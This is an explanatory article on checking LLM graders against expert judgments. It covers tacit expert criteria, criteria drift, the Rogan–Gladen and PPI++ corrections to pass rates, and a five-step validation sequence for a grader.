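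The editing results may also be optimistic. Averaged over the experts, accuracy never rose above 25.4% at any fixed number of edits, so the 29.4% in the table probably reflects the best number of edits for each expert. A single example raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 8.0 points, depending on which example was used.

Averaged over the editing runs, the model's accuracy was 33% to 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4% to 10% for innovativeness, need and competitive advantage. Lin and colleagues explain that a grader can judge the first three from the proposal's text, while judging the other three takes outside knowledge and personal values. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, since it also depends on outside knowledge. An accuracy of 4% is so low that the model probably scored innovativeness consistently higher or consistently lower than the experts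 did, which is a simpler problem than being unable to judge it.

### Judgment that experts can't fully put into words

Lin and colleagues think stated criteria didn't help because expert judgment is partly tacit, relying on knowledge that experts can't fully describe. A water specialist might distrust a report because its readings look too regular, without ever having a rule about regularity. The attorneys in JudgmentBench fit this account, since they recognised better legal work when comparing answers but barely did when scoring with a rubric.

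But the editing experiment is weak evidence for it. AlphaEdit was built to insert facts, and an 8-billion-parameter model may be unable to use a scoring policy inserted this way. A stronger grader with the same criteria in its prompt might follow them well. The experts also filled in the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so their criteria may be explanations they came up with later. The study does support collecting scored examples along with the criteria, because the examples can contain information that the criteria leave out.

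The experts' standards also changed. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same, 37.5% were one point higher and 25% were one point lower. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight, so the agreement rate is very uncertain. But a grader can't be expected to match an expert's old scores more closely than the expert does when rescoring.

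A person's grading standards can change within a single session. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps people create automatic checks for LLM output. A model proposes criteria, the user edits them and marks some outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. Nine software practitioners used it on a task of identifying well-known people and things in tweets.

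The practitioners needed criteria before they could grade, but grading changed their criteria. They noticed kinds of error they hadn't thought of, reinterpreted existing criteria, and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. The task needed no professional training, so the study doesn't show how much domain experts' criteria drift.

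Drift in an expert's standard is often an improvement, because the later standard takes more cases into account. It becomes a problem when a team mixes grades from before and after the change. If an expert decides at report 30 that every well report must name its laboratory, the first 29 grades follow the old standard, and a grader that applies the new rule will seem to get some of them wrong.

A few grades can still help a lot when a person chooses the criteria. In a separate test on product descriptions, EvalGen used criteria chosen by the researchers and 16 graded outputs. Its four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions. A fully automatic tool had all 100 grades but chose its own criteria, and its nine checks caught 49%. Both tools wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions, which is too many for most uses.

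### Correcting a pass rate without changing the grader

Expert grades can be used to estimate what share of a whole batch, such as 1,000 reports, an expert would pass, even if the grader keeps making mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a formula for this that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests.

Let T be the true pass rate, S the grader's pass rate on correct work, and F its false-pass rate, which is the share of flawed reports that it passes. The reports that the grader passes are a mixture of correct and flawed ones, so its observed pass rate is

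O = S × T + F × (1 − T)

Solving for T gives

T = (O − F) / (S − F)

Suppose a grader passes 75% of the batch. In a sample that experts have also graded, it passes 95% of the correct reports and 30% of the flawed ones. The estimated share of correct reports in the batch is (0.75 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 0.69. In a batch of 1,000, about 692 reports would be correct and 308 flawed. The grader would pass about 658 of the correct reports and 92 of the flawed ones, for a total of 750, or 75%.

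With these error rates, the uncorrected rate is too high when fewer than 86% of the reports are correct. When more than 86% are correct, it is too low because wrongly failed reports outnumber wrongly passed ones.

The estimate's margin of error depends mostly on the number of expert grades. For this example, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 77% if the experts graded 100 correct and 100 flawed reports. With 20 of each, the interval is 55% to 91%, which is too wide to show whether the uncorrected 75% was too high or too low.

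The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The experts' verdicts are right. If they disagree, someone has to settle on one verdict before calculating the error rates.
- The two error rates are the same in the batch as in the sample. The share of correct reports can differ, but the flaws can't be harder to spot. If the false-pass rate in the new batch were really 0.45, the true pass rate would be 0.60, not 0.69.
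- The grader can tell correct work from flawed work. If S and F are close together, the formula divides by a number near zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable.
- The sample has enough reports of both kinds. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checked whether recommended products existed in a catalogue, had only three labelled examples of non-existent items for one catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates there came out below zero.

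The usual margin of error also requires the graded sample to be independent of the batch, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) specifies.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of points from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs came from two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that GPT-5.4's error rates were the same for such pairs.

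An alternative called PPI++ starts from the experts' pass rate on a sample of the batch and adjusts it using the grader:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the batch − grader's rate on the sample)

Suppose experts pass 70% of a random sample, and the grader passes 76% of the same sample and 75% of the batch. With λ = 1, the estimate is 69%. In practice, λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The same approach works for average scores, but it needs a sample from the work under evaluation. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can be biased if the sample and the batch differ. The Rogan–Gladen formula can reuse an older sample if the grader's error rates haven't changed.

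Neither method corrects individual grades. In the example, about 92 of the 750 reports that the grader passed are flawed, but the formula can't identify them, so a householder whose report is among them still gets the wrong verdict. The comments don't change either, so a writer whose report wrongly passed still doesn't learn about the error. An agency can use the correction to monitor the overall quality of its reports, but not to decide which ones to send out.

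### A validation sequence

A team can test a grader in five steps before relying on it. The studies above support the individual steps, but none tested the whole sequence.

The first step is to choose reports from the real work, including difficult cases, and have at least two experts grade each one. They should not see each other's grades or the LLM's, because people tend to move towards a verdict they have already seen. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the LLM grader's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls the labels towards that verdict. The team should save the original grades before the experts discuss their differences, because those grades show how closely the experts agreed. Any new rule from the discussion should go in the rubric.

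Next, the team should calculate the grader's error rates on correct and flawed reports separately, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a net figure. The grader in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, but the overall rate shifted by only 4 percentage points. The team should also report the counts, because rates from small samples are uncertain. A grader that catches all 10 flawed reports in a sample could still pass about 26% of flawed reports in general, while one that catches all 30 is unlikely to pass more than 10%. If writers will see the grader's comments, experts should also check whether those comments identify the most serious flaw.

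The third step is to revise the rubric, the examples or the model using one part of the graded reports. If the criteria change, the experts need to review their earlier grades. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend recording which criteria changed during tuning and why the team stopped, so that readers can judge how closely the set-up was fitted to its sample.

The fourth is to test the final version on reports that were not used in the revision, with grades that follow the final criteria. If a team changes the rubric after seeing the test results, it has used those reports for revision and needs new ones for the next test. The size of this second sample should depend on the decision. A few dozen reports can expose a grader that fails nearly everything, but they can't show that a grader misses fewer than 1% of dangerous errors.

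The last step is to repeat the check when the model, the work or the experts' standards change. For a new model version, the team can rerun the grader on the reports experts have already graded, which takes almost no work if the team recorded the old version and date. When the work changes, for example from household wells to city water systems, the old reports no longer represent it and experts have to grade new ones. Changes in the experts' standards are harder to notice. Having experts regrade a few old reports without seeing their first grades would show whether a new disagreement comes from the grader or from a shift in their standards.
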